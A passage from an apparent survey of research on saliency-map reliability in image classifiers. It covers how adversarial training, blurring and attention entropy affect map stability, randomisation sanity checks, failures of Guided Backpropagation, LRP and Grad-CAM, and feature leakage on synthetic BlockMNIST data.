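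In such a network the sparser map is accurate, because the network relies on fewer inputs. For deep networks, Chalasani and colleagues have experiments but no proof. In their deep networks, a penalty on the size of the weights produced much less sparse maps than adversarial training did, so shrinking weights may not be the whole explanation. The Gini index does not depend on where the high scores are, so a map that marks only one pixel of sky gets nearly the highest possible value.

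### Stability relative to the output

Bhusal and colleagues measured stability in two ways. For input-side stability, they added random noise to an image, kept the noisy copy if the prediction was unchanged, and compared the saliency maps of the two images with the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical maps. On all three datasets, the standard model's maps were the least stable, adversarial training made them more stable, and blurring improved stability further. However, random noise is a milder test than a deliberate attack.

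For output-side stability they used Relative Output Stability (ROS), a measure from Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. It divides the relative change in the attribution $e$ by the change in the logits $h$:

$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|h(x)-h(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

The maximum runs over nearby inputs $x'$ with the same predicted class, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a lower value means a more stable attribution. Agarwal and colleagues divide by the change in the logits because they think an attribution should change when the model's behaviour changes and otherwise stay the same.

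For example, suppose a map of two pixels changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4). The relative changes are 0.2 and −0.2, which form a vector of length 0.28. ROS is then 0.28 if the logits moved by 1, and 2.8 if they moved by only 0.1.

| Dataset and attribution | Gini index: standard, adversarial, adversarial with blurring | ROS: standard, adversarial, adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, vanilla gradient | 0.54, 0.74, 0.73 | 11.03, 13.12, 11.77 |
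| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.77, 0.83, 0.82 | 7.26, 9.19, 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, vanilla gradient | 0.49, 0.68, 0.67 | 2.33, 2.55, 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.61, 0.71, 0.71 | 4.25, 4.48, 4.36 |
| Imagenette, vanilla gradient | 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 | 2.74, 2.88, 2.77 |
| Imagenette, integrated gradients | 0.63, 0.66, 0.67 | 5.56, 5.60, 5.57 |

*Sparsity (higher is sparser) and Relative Output Stability (lower is more stable), from Bhusal and colleagues.*

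Adversarial training made ROS worse in all six rows. The vanilla gradient's score rose by 19% on Fashion-MNIST, 9% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on Imagenette. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that a robust model's explanations can fluctuate even when its logits hardly change.

ROS can also rise when the map changes no more than before. Adversarial training keeps the logits steadier, which shrinks the denominator. It also pushes many pixel scores close to zero, and the numerator divides by those scores. A pixel whose score goes from 0.001 to 0.002 therefore counts as much as one that goes from 0.5 to 1, although the first change would be invisible on a heatmap. Both effects would fit the SSIM results, where the robust models' maps changed less. The ROS figures show that the map changes more in proportion to the output, but it can still look steadier.

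### Blurring the feature maps

The extra block takes the feature maps $A$ of an early layer, blurs each one with a Gaussian filter $\mathcal{G}_\sigma$, mixes the blurred maps with a learned convolution, and adds the result to the original:

$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal{G}_\sigma(A)\big)$$

Blurring removes abrupt changes between adjacent positions, which could otherwise cause abrupt changes in the gradient. The original $A$ stays in the sum so that the network doesn't lose detail it needs.

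For the vanilla gradient, the block recovered about two thirds of the lost output-side stability on Fashion-MNIST and about four fifths on Imagenette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, Bhusal and colleagues give a score of 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another. That difference is nearly as large as the whole effect of adversarial training in that row.

The position of the block also matters. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone left the vanilla gradient's ROS 0.22 above the standard model's. When the block came after the second or third stage of the network instead of the first, the difference was 0.23 or 0.24, slightly worse than with no block.

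A filter can improve one attribution and harm another in the same network. On Fashion-MNIST, a median filter lowered the vanilla gradient's ROS to 10.01, better than the standard model's 11.03. The same filter raised the ROS of integrated gradients to 11.94, compared with 9.19 for adversarial training alone.

Bhusal and colleagues also tested faithfulness with ROAD, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first, fills the gaps with noisy averages of their neighbours, and records how far the model's performance drops. A larger drop suggests that the map found pixels the model relies on. Adversarial training raised the score for integrated gradients from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on Imagenette. On Fashion-MNIST it made almost no difference, and blurring lowered the score from 0.31 to 0.28. These comparisons are between different networks, so a larger drop may also mean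 that a network is more sensitive to missing pixels.

### What people made of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues tested whether people noticed the difference by showing vanilla gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student saw maps from all three models for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without knowing which model was which. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

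| Rating | Standard | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

*Mean ratings from 65 students, from Bhusal and colleagues.*

Nearly all of the gain in trust came from adversarial training, and blurring added only 0.06. Blurring made more difference when the students saw the three maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible. The blurred model's map was chosen by 58%, the plain adversarially trained model's by 27% and the standard model's by 15%. Some students said the standard maps were too noisy and the adversarially trained ones were sharper but incomplete.

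On both datasets, the two models that the students trusted more were about ten percentage points less accurate than the standard model. The students could not know this from a map, and the study did not test whether they could tell right predictions from wrong ones or find a fault in a model.

### Attention maps in transformers

All of these networks were convolutional, and all the maps came from gradients. Transformers offer another kind of map, which comes directly from values the network computes as it processes an image. For each of a photograph's 196 patches, an attention layer in the vision transformer ViT-B/16 scores every patch in the image, and a softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weights determine how much information each patch receives from the others. An attention map displays them as a heatmap, on the assumption that patches with large weights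 matter to the prediction.

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the stability of such a map depends on its entropy, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. For a row of weights $A_1, \dots, A_T$ over $T$ patches, the entropy is

$$\mathrm{Ent}(A) = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} A_j \log A_j$$

With four patches, equal weights give the maximum entropy, $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.17. With 196 patches, the maximum is about 5.28.

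Suppose the entropy of a layer can never fall below some floor $\mathrm{Ent}_{\min}$, whatever image it receives. An attack can then move the attention only between patterns whose entropy is above the floor, so the change is at most the largest distance between two such patterns:

$$\|A_{attack} - A_{init}\| \;\le\; \max_{\mathrm{Ent}(A),\,\mathrm{Ent}(B)\,\ge\,\mathrm{Ent}_{\min}} \|A - B\|$$

With two patches and no floor, an attack could move all the weight from one patch to the other, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. With a floor of 0.5, neither weight can exceed about 0.8, and the largest move is from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8), a distance of 0.85. If the floor is at the maximum, the weights must be equal and an attack cannot change the map.

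The floor comes from a theorem by Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*. Let $\sigma$ be the size of the weight matrix that produces the raw scores, multiplied by a measure of the size of the layer's input. The entropy is then at least

$$\log\big(1+(T-1)\beta\big) + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,\beta}{1+(T-1)\beta}, \qquad \beta = e^{-\sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}}$$

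For 196 patches, this floor is 5.28 when $\sigma$ is 0, 3.66 when $\sigma$ is 5, and 0.09 when $\sigma$ is 10. Moderate growth in the weights therefore removes nearly all the protection the floor provides.

This formula for the entropy floor does not include curvature, so two networks with equally low curvature can have very different floors. Low curvature makes gradients more stable, but an attention map is an intermediate result of the network and contains no gradients. A larger learning rate can lower the floor because it tends to increase $\sigma$. When Zhai and colleagues doubled the learning rate of a well-tuned vision transformer, its attention entropy collapsed to nearly zero and training failed.

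The proof by Mehrpanah and colleagues covers only the largest possible change. A transformer with a low floor might still have steady attention maps in practice, so the claim that robustness training does not carry over depends on their experiments. They attacked attention maps of ViT-B/16 on Imagenette and measured sensitivity on the same 0-to-2 scale as for gradients. The table covers three kinds of map: the raw weights of the final layer, a "rollout" that follows attention through all the layers, and a version that combines attention with gradients.

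| Attention and training | Final layer | Rollout | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ordinary | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Softmax, larger learning rate | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Softmax, adversarial training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Kernel, ordinary | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Kernel, larger learning rate | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| Kernel, adversarial training | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

*Sensitivity of attention maps on Imagenette (lower is more stable), from Mehrpanah and colleagues.*

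With softmax attention, the larger learning rate nearly tripled the sensitivity of the rollout map, although it had made the vanilla gradient steadier. An explicit penalty on the gradient raised the rollout map's sensitivity similarly. Adversarial training made the softmax maps steadier, but their average entropy was 5.27, almost the maximum. Such maps are steady because they give nearly every patch the same weight, so a viewer learns very little from them.

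To test whether the softmax was responsible, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced it with a form of kernel attention. Softmax attention computes its weights as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top)$, where the queries $Q$ and keys $K$ are two learned descriptions of the patches and their product gives the raw scores. The replacement uses $\phi(Q)\phi(K)^\top$, where $\phi$ is a function that acts on each number separately. These weights need not add up to 1, so the entropy floor no longer applies. With this change, the larger learning rate reduced the sensitivity of the final-layer map from 0.47 to 0.33 and that of the rollout map from 0.29 to 0.17.

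This supports their explanation, but both maps were still less stable than those of the ordinary softmax model, and the map that includes gradients got worse. The improvement in stability appeared only when $\phi$ was GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. With the four alternatives they tried, including the ReLU and softplus, maps became less stable as the learning rate rose. Removing the normalisation is therefore not enough, as Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge.

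The results on smaller images are also mixed. On STL10, a dataset with few labelled images, the larger learning rate raised the rollout sensitivity of the kernel model from 0.12 to 0.61. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the sensitivity of the final-layer map from 0.91 to almost zero with ordinary softmax attention, while the rollout map got slightly worse. Steadier gradients are therefore weak evidence about the stability of attention maps, so anyone who uses these maps has to test them directly.

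### Whether the method or the network is at fault

When a saliency map changes, the cause may be the attribution method or the network. Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, trace most of the problem to networks with jagged decision boundaries. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that common robustness scores cannot separate the two causes. These scores treat two inputs as similar if they look alike or have close pixel values. If the network responds differently to them, a good attribution should also differ, but that difference worsens the method's score.

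Requiring the predicted class to stay the same is only a partial remedy, because the probability of "cat" can fall from 99% to 51% without changing the class. Predictions may also be less stable than people assume. In one example, Kiourti and colleagues changed each pixel value by a random amount of up to 0.05, and the network misclassified about half of the resulting images. With a limit of 0.06, it misclassified 85%.

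Their alternative definition takes the output into account. An input $\tilde{x}$ is similar to $x$ if it belongs to the set

$$S = \big\{\tilde{x} : |F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta,\ \ \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho\big\}$$

where $F_y$ is the logit of the predicted class, $\delta$ limits how far that logit may move and $\rho$ limits the distance between the inputs. Their score, Output Similarity-based Robustness, is the average distance between the attribution of $x$ and the attributions of inputs in this set.

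Such inputs are hard to find by adding noise, so Kiourti and colleagues generate them. For each image, they train a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from the original. They add a penalty involving the logit and a term that keeps the predicted class the same.

Kiourti and colleagues then scored several attribution methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. For each dataset they used one well-trained network and one whose training they had stopped after one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10 the two networks had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. An older score, which looks for nearby training images of the same class, ranked integrated gradients last on the good network and fourth on the bad one. The new score put the methods in the same order on both networks for all three datasets. The researchers take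 this as a sign that the new score measures the method instead of the network.

However, the order of the methods could stay constant for a simpler reason. Some methods produce larger numbers than others on any network, and the score measures distances between attributions without adjusting for scale. Agarwal and colleagues had used relative changes so that they could compare methods with different ranges.

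The way the similar images are generated is also a problem. The experiments set $\delta$ to 5, which is a large difference for a logit. As Kiourti and colleagues write it, the penalty is 5 for an image whose logit equals the original's and 0 for one whose logit is at least 5 lower. It therefore pushes the generated images away from the original output, the opposite of what the definition requires, and only the other terms counteract this. In the example they plot, the logit differences still spread across the permitted range.

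SmoothGrad ranked second in stability by Kiourti and colleagues' new score but had the lowest faithfulness, while integrated gradients were less stable and more faithful. Lim and colleagues had derived a similar trade-off for their own method, in which a map that stays valid over a wider neighbourhood must contain fewer features. Kiourti and colleagues did not test robust models, so their score might rank the methods differently after robustness training.

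Similar outputs also don't guarantee that the network used the same features. The classifier in the meadow example gives "horse" the same logit whether it relies on the fence or the water trough. The two nearly identical photographs are similar under the new definition, so correctly highlighting the fence in one and the trough in the other would still count against the attribution method.

Relative Representation Stability, another measure from Agarwal and colleagues, handles this case better. It divides the change in the attribution by the change in the network's hidden representation, where a switch from fence to trough would probably show up. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the need for it with a small network that separates two rings of points. Some slightly altered points kept their predicted class, but their hidden representations moved far from those of the original points and resembled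 those of the other class.

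## Maps that highlight regions the network cannot use

Two experiments can show that an attribution method, rather than the network, is at fault, because the researchers altered the network and so knew something about the correct map in advance. In one, they erased what the network had learned, so the map should change. In the other, they stopped part of the image from affecting the output, so the map should give that part a score of zero.

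### Replacing the trained weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the image. This took 17 steps for their largest network, the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. After each step they recomputed the map for the same photograph and compared it with the original. Randomising one layer at a time and leaving the others intact gave similar results. If a map looks the same after all the weights have been randomised, it does not explain what the network learned in training.

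The vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back to the image, hardly changed, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. However, the result for Grad-CAM depends on the measure. By structural similarity (SSIM) on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of Guided Backpropagation.

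With integrated gradients, the bird's shape was still visible in the map for a photograph of a junco after several steps. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the ranking by signed score lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the top layers changed. This happens because integrated gradients multiply each average slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline. Suppose three pixels have values of 0, 0.1 and 0.9 and the baseline is black. Slopes of 2, −1 and 1 give scores of 0, −0.1 and 0.9, while slopes of −1, 2 and −2 give 0, 0.2 and −1.8. Both nonzero scores have switched sign, but a heatmap of absolute values still shows one bright pixel, one dim one and one black one.

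Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs neither a network nor training data. Its output looked strikingly like Guided Backpropagation maps. A person who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, although an edge detector would produce the same outline.

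### How Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, prove that in a simple random network Guided Backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image. Their network has one layer of random convolutional filters, a ReLU and a layer of random output weights. For each small patch $y$ of the image, the map adds up the filters $w_i$ that the patch switches on, each multiplied by a function $h$ of its output weight $V_i$:

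$$\sum_{i\,:\;w_i \cdot y > 0} h(V_i)\, w_i$$

The vanilla gradient uses the output weights as they are, so $h(V) = V$. Guided Backpropagation uses $h(V) = \max(0, V)$.

For example, consider a two-pixel patch, $y = (1, 0)$, and the four filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The patch activates the first two, which add up to (2, 0). Now suppose each filter occurs twice, once with an output weight of 1 and once with −1. In the vanilla gradient the two copies cancel, giving (0, 0). Guided Backpropagation drops the copies with negative weights and returns (2, 0), which is the patch at twice its brightness. The network outputs 0 for every image, so the vanilla gradient is correct and the Guided Backpropagation map only reproduces the input.

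With random weights the cancellation is imperfect, and the vanilla gradient looks like noise. Nie and colleagues confirmed both predictions on a photograph of a tabby cat. In a random network with 256 filters, the cat was recognisable in the Guided Backpropagation map but not in the vanilla gradient. The effect depends on small filters, because averaging a modest number of them is enough to recover a small patch. A network without convolutions, in which every unit is connected to the whole image, gave a poorer picture with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

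The proof does not cover trained networks, where the recovery is only partial. In a trained VGG-16, the convolutional layers filter out many patches, which removes much of the background and makes the map look selective. The dense layers, which combine the features into class scores, have almost no influence on the map. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised the dense ones, the map stayed nearly the same.

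They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The vanilla gradient changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map barely did, even though it should have reflected the new prediction.

### How the later layers lose their influence

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different problem in several related methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with a score at the output and passes it back layer by layer. A common version divides each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. At each layer, this multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries.

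Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of the form $C = c\,\gamma^\top$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed vectors. For any starting scores $v$,

$$C v = (\gamma \cdot v)\, c$$

The choice of class determines $v$, but $v$ now affects only the number in brackets. Every class therefore gets the same map $c$ multiplied by a different number, and rescaling the heatmap removes the effect of that number.

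A two-unit example shows how quickly this can happen. Let every layer multiply the scores by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

and let the scores start at (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". After one layer they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After five layers they are (0.5002, 0.4998) and (0.4998, 0.5002), so the two maps are practically identical. If the top right entry were −0.4 instead, the matrix would only rotate and shrink the scores, and the two lists would stay at right angles through any number of layers. Ordinary gradients keep their negative entries and do not have this problem.

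For one photograph, this version of LRP produced almost the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Across 200 ImageNet photographs, its maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class were also nearly identical. Of the eight modified methods that Sixt and colleagues examined, only DeepLIFT clearly depended on the later layers. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative scores influence each other, and it failed too when the researchers removed that step. Guided Backpropagation also failed, but for the reason Nie and colleagues had given.

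Sixt and colleagues also found that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code had kept Guided Backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. The maps are insensitive to later layers, but the original claim that they do not depend on the model at all was too strong.

The backward rule may still preserve some useful information. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that these maps represent the input information the network uses, rather than scores for the inputs. Even if that is right, anyone who reads the heatmap as importance scores will misunderstand it.

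### Disputes over the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can decide the result. An ImageNet photograph usually has one object in the middle. A random network may respond most strongly to that object, and a trained network may depend on it, so similar maps for the two networks could both be correct.

They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of classes. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, which determined the label, for the trained network, but both pictures for a random network. This shows that Guided Backpropagation can reflect training, which is compatible with the analysis by Nie and colleagues because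 trained convolutional layers filter out patches. It does not show that the later layers matter, because the comparison was with a fully random network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise how researchers score the randomisation test. Researchers usually measure the SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation, and count a low value as good. They prove that random noise gets a very low value, because two unrelated noise patterns have nothing in common. A vanilla gradient may therefore score well partly because it is noisy.

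They also show that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can, so a correct map leaves the grass dark before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the early layers also tend to remain dominant. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into the same random layer, and every signal in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of matching it. In a ResNet, skip connections carry signals past the randomised weights, so the logits can also stay similar.

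Binder and colleagues then compared the randomisation test with a measure of faithfulness. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 regions with the highest scores in each map and recorded how much the prediction weakened. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the vanilla gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. This result doesn't prove that the better-scoring methods explain the choice of class. Most of these photographs show a single object, and blurring its details will weaken the prediction even if the map would have marked the same details for every class.

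Binder and colleagues still accept that a map should react when the weights change. They recommend the test as a yes-or-no check but reject it as a way to rank the methods that pass. Two of them later worked with Hedström, Weber and colleagues on *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), which proposes two repairs. One averages over several samples to reduce the effect of noise, and the other drops the similarity score. An earlier version, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), reports that both changes made the test more reliable. Other researchers still use the original procedure, for instance to check the maps of a new vision transformer in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

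Guided Backpropagation and the common version of LRP produce nearly the same map for different classes. This is the simplest finding about them, and none of the objections above affects it, because the comparison involves no random weights.

### A network with a dead zone

Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test, but it can still highlight parts of an image that have no effect on the output, as Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) show in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. This can happen because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average gradient of the output over the map's cells, and applies that weight to every cell.

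Suppose a network has one feature map with two cells. The upper cell is 1, the lower cell is 3, and the logit is twice the upper cell. The logit's slope is 2 for the upper cell and 0 for the lower one, so the average slope is 1. Grad-CAM multiplies both cells by this average, giving them scores of 1 and 3. The lower cell therefore appears three times as bright as the upper one, even though it has no influence on the logit.

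Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a general version of this for a random network with one convolutional layer, a pooling layer that keeps the largest value in each small block, and one linear layer. They set all the weights that connect the lower half of the pooled feature maps to the output to zero. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score at cell $(i,j)$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{GC}_{ij}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\|m\|_2$$

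Here $V$ is the number of filters, $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the sizes of the feature maps before and after pooling, and $\tau$ is the spread of the random weights. Only $\|m\|_2$, which measures the brightness of the patch $m$ under the cell, varies across the image. The bound is the same whether or not the cell is connected to the output, so Grad-CAM is expected to highlight any part of the image that isn't black.

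The theorem describes an average over random networks. Their output weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the total at a given cell is positive in only about half of them, and Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets it to zero in the rest. The theorem therefore cannot establish what happens after training.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG-16 and trained it on ImageNet. The last feature maps of their network have 14 rows, and they permanently set the dense layer's connections to the lower nine to zero. The remaining five rows still draw on much of the image, because each convolution combines neighbouring positions, but they do not depend on the bottom 54 pixel rows. No change in this dead zone, which covers 24% of the image, can affect any logit. The network still correctly classified 66.5% of the validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask.

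They then made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the dead zone. For the first set they joined pieces of two ImageNet photographs, and for the second they used an image generator to produce pictures of one animal stacked on another. They measured the share of a map $\Lambda$ that fell in the dead zone as

$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\|\Lambda_{\text{dead zone}}\|_2}{\|\Lambda\|_2}$$

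| Method | How it weights the feature maps | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average slope | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Positive slopes, adjusted with higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average slope, with strongly active cells counting more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | Logit when the feature map is used as a mask on the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
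| Ablation-CAM | Drop in the logit when the feature map is removed | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Weights chosen to keep the logit of the masked image high | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern shared by the feature maps | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | Separate slope for every cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |

*Average value of μ, multiplied by 100 (the correct value is 0), from Taimeskhanov and colleagues.*

Because $\mu$ is a ratio of lengths, these numbers are not percentages of the total score. A uniform map would score about 49. Grad-CAM's 22.7 corresponds to about 5% of the sum of squared scores, so most of its map was in the part of the image that could affect the prediction. The values varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on the joined photographs. Even so, a viewer who saw the lower animal highlighted would wrongly conclude that it had contributed to the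 prediction.

Better weights do not solve the problem. Ablation-CAM, for example, removes a whole feature map and measures the effect on the logit directly. In this network the entire effect comes from the upper five rows, but Ablation-CAM still applies the resulting weight to all 14 rows.

HiResCAM avoids the error by multiplying each cell by its own slope, which gives 2 and 0 in the two-cell example. However, its maps for the masked network were blank over the lower 61% of the image, although only 24% is in the dead zone. The rest of the blank area can affect the output through the overlapping filters, but stretching the 14-row grid to the size of the image does not account for that overlap. A score of zero in this test therefore doesn't guarantee a correct map.

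The averaging error also depends on the architecture. In a ResNet-50, the last step before the output layer averages each feature map over all its cells, so every cell in a map has the same slope. Averaging the slopes therefore changes nothing, and Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer gives the same result as HiResCAM, up to a constant factor. Taimeskhanov and colleagues have not yet extended their theory to such networks.

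### Why training would not remove these errors

These experiments all used standard models, so any conclusions about robust models are inferred from how the methods work. The inference is stronger for some methods than for others.

The inference that regularisation would not fix this problem is strongest for Grad-CAM. Adversarial training would leave the masked network's connections to the lower nine rows at zero, and Grad-CAM would still apply the average slope to all 14 rows. The feature maps would probably stay active in the lower rows too, because a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere. A filter that responds to fur in the upper part of the image, where it is useful, also responds to fur at the bottom. Adversarial training could make the highlighted area brighter or dimmer by changing the filters, and it could make the map steadier. A penalty on the Grad-CAM map itself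 might darken the lower rows, but only by suppressing values that never affected the output.

For the common version of LRP, the theorem requires matrices without negative entries, which the backward rule produces for any weights. Robustness training could change how quickly the maps for different classes become similar, but it would not restore the negative contributions that the rule leaves out.

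The case is weaker for Guided Backpropagation. The proof by Nie and colleagues assumes random weights, and their account of trained networks relies partly on measurements of one standard VGG-16. A robust model has different filters, which could let different patches through. The Guided Backpropagation map for a robust model would probably still be a filtered copy of the image, but only an experiment could show how much it depends on the predicted class.

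Changing the attribution method is a more direct remedy. In the masked network, changing pixels in the dead zone does not affect the logit, so the vanilla gradient and integrated gradients are exactly zero there, even before any robustness training.

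## Synthetic images in which the right answer is known

Researchers can also compose every training image themselves, so that they know which part determines the label and can compare a saliency map with it. On the simplest images of this kind, adversarial training corrects the map almost completely.

### One digit and one empty block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, the null block, contains a square with two diagonals in every image. Each block is equally likely to be on top.

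They trained a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network, each with and without adversarial training. All reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the null block changed almost no predictions, so a correct map should mark only the digit. The vanilla gradients of the standard models marked both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained models marked only the digit. The result was the same with other pairs of digits and with all ten.

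Five other methods also marked the null block in the standard models: integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and occlusion, which covers patches of the image and records the change in the output. Of these, only LRP marked it in the robust models, and only on the ResNet-18.

Shah and colleagues call this error feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also marks places where the informative feature appears in other images. To test the idea, they made a second dataset in which the digit was always on top. The gradients of standard models trained on it marked only the digit. These models had learned the digit's position as well as its shape, since their accuracy fell to about 55% when the digit was at the bottom.

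The leaked slopes are correct as slopes, because drawing part of a digit in the null block could change the logit. But a person reading the heatmap would conclude that the square with diagonals in that block had contributed to the prediction.

### Why the slopes leak

Shah and colleagues prove that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the dataset. In its smallest form, each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which is also the label, and the other nine are 0. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width and assumes that training converges. Training then leads to a max-margin classifier, the one whose lowest score for a correct label is as high as possible for weights of a given total size. For the ten-number inputs, Shah and colleagues find such a classifier. Up to a constant factor, its output is

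$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1+s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-s), \qquad s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

The network adds the first five numbers. Only one of them is nonzero, so the sum equals the label. The sum changes at the same rate with each number, so the gradient is the same at all five positions, wherever the 1 or −1 is. The gradient is zero at the last five positions, which never contain information. A trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

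Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would avoid the error here, because the four empty positions equal the baseline and so score zero. In BlockMNIST, the null block contains bright lines, so it can still get a nonzero score.

A sum is easy to attack. If an attacker can change every number by 0.35, the five changes add up to 1.75 and turn a sum of 1 into −0.75. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads instead to a network with separate units for each position:

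$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_i - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_i - 1)\big]$$

Here a number between −1/3 and 1/3 has no effect. If the third number is 1 and the rest are 0, only the third has a nonzero slope, so the gradient marks the right position. Under the same attack, the third number falls to 0.65 and adds 0.95 to the output. The other four fall to −0.35 and subtract 0.05 each. The output is 0.75, which still has the correct sign.

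The proof for robust models depends on this conjecture, which cannot be right in every detail. Shah and colleagues state it for attack limits close to 0.5, but at 0.5 the same calculation gives 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = −1.5, which produces the wrong label. A wider range of ignored values would fix this. In their experiment with a limit of 0.35, the robust network's gradients marked the correct position.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) provides related evidence from images of digits with an added letter "A" unrelated to the label. Noise on the letter disturbed even a standard ResNet-18 less than noise on the digit did, and the difference was much larger for a robust ResNet-18.

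### Steadier training that still leaks

Other kinds of robustness training reduce leakage much less. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, trained BlockMNIST models in eight ways. They measured leakage as the average length of the integrated gradients in the null block, which should be zero.

| Training | Leakage | Accuracy |
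|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.66 | 99.1% |
| Adversarial, attacks of many steps | 2.31 | 99.0% |
| Adversarial, attacks of one step | 3.32 | 99.0% |
| Softplus instead of ReLU | 3.53 | 98.5% |
| Penalty on curvature | 4.26 | 98.5% |
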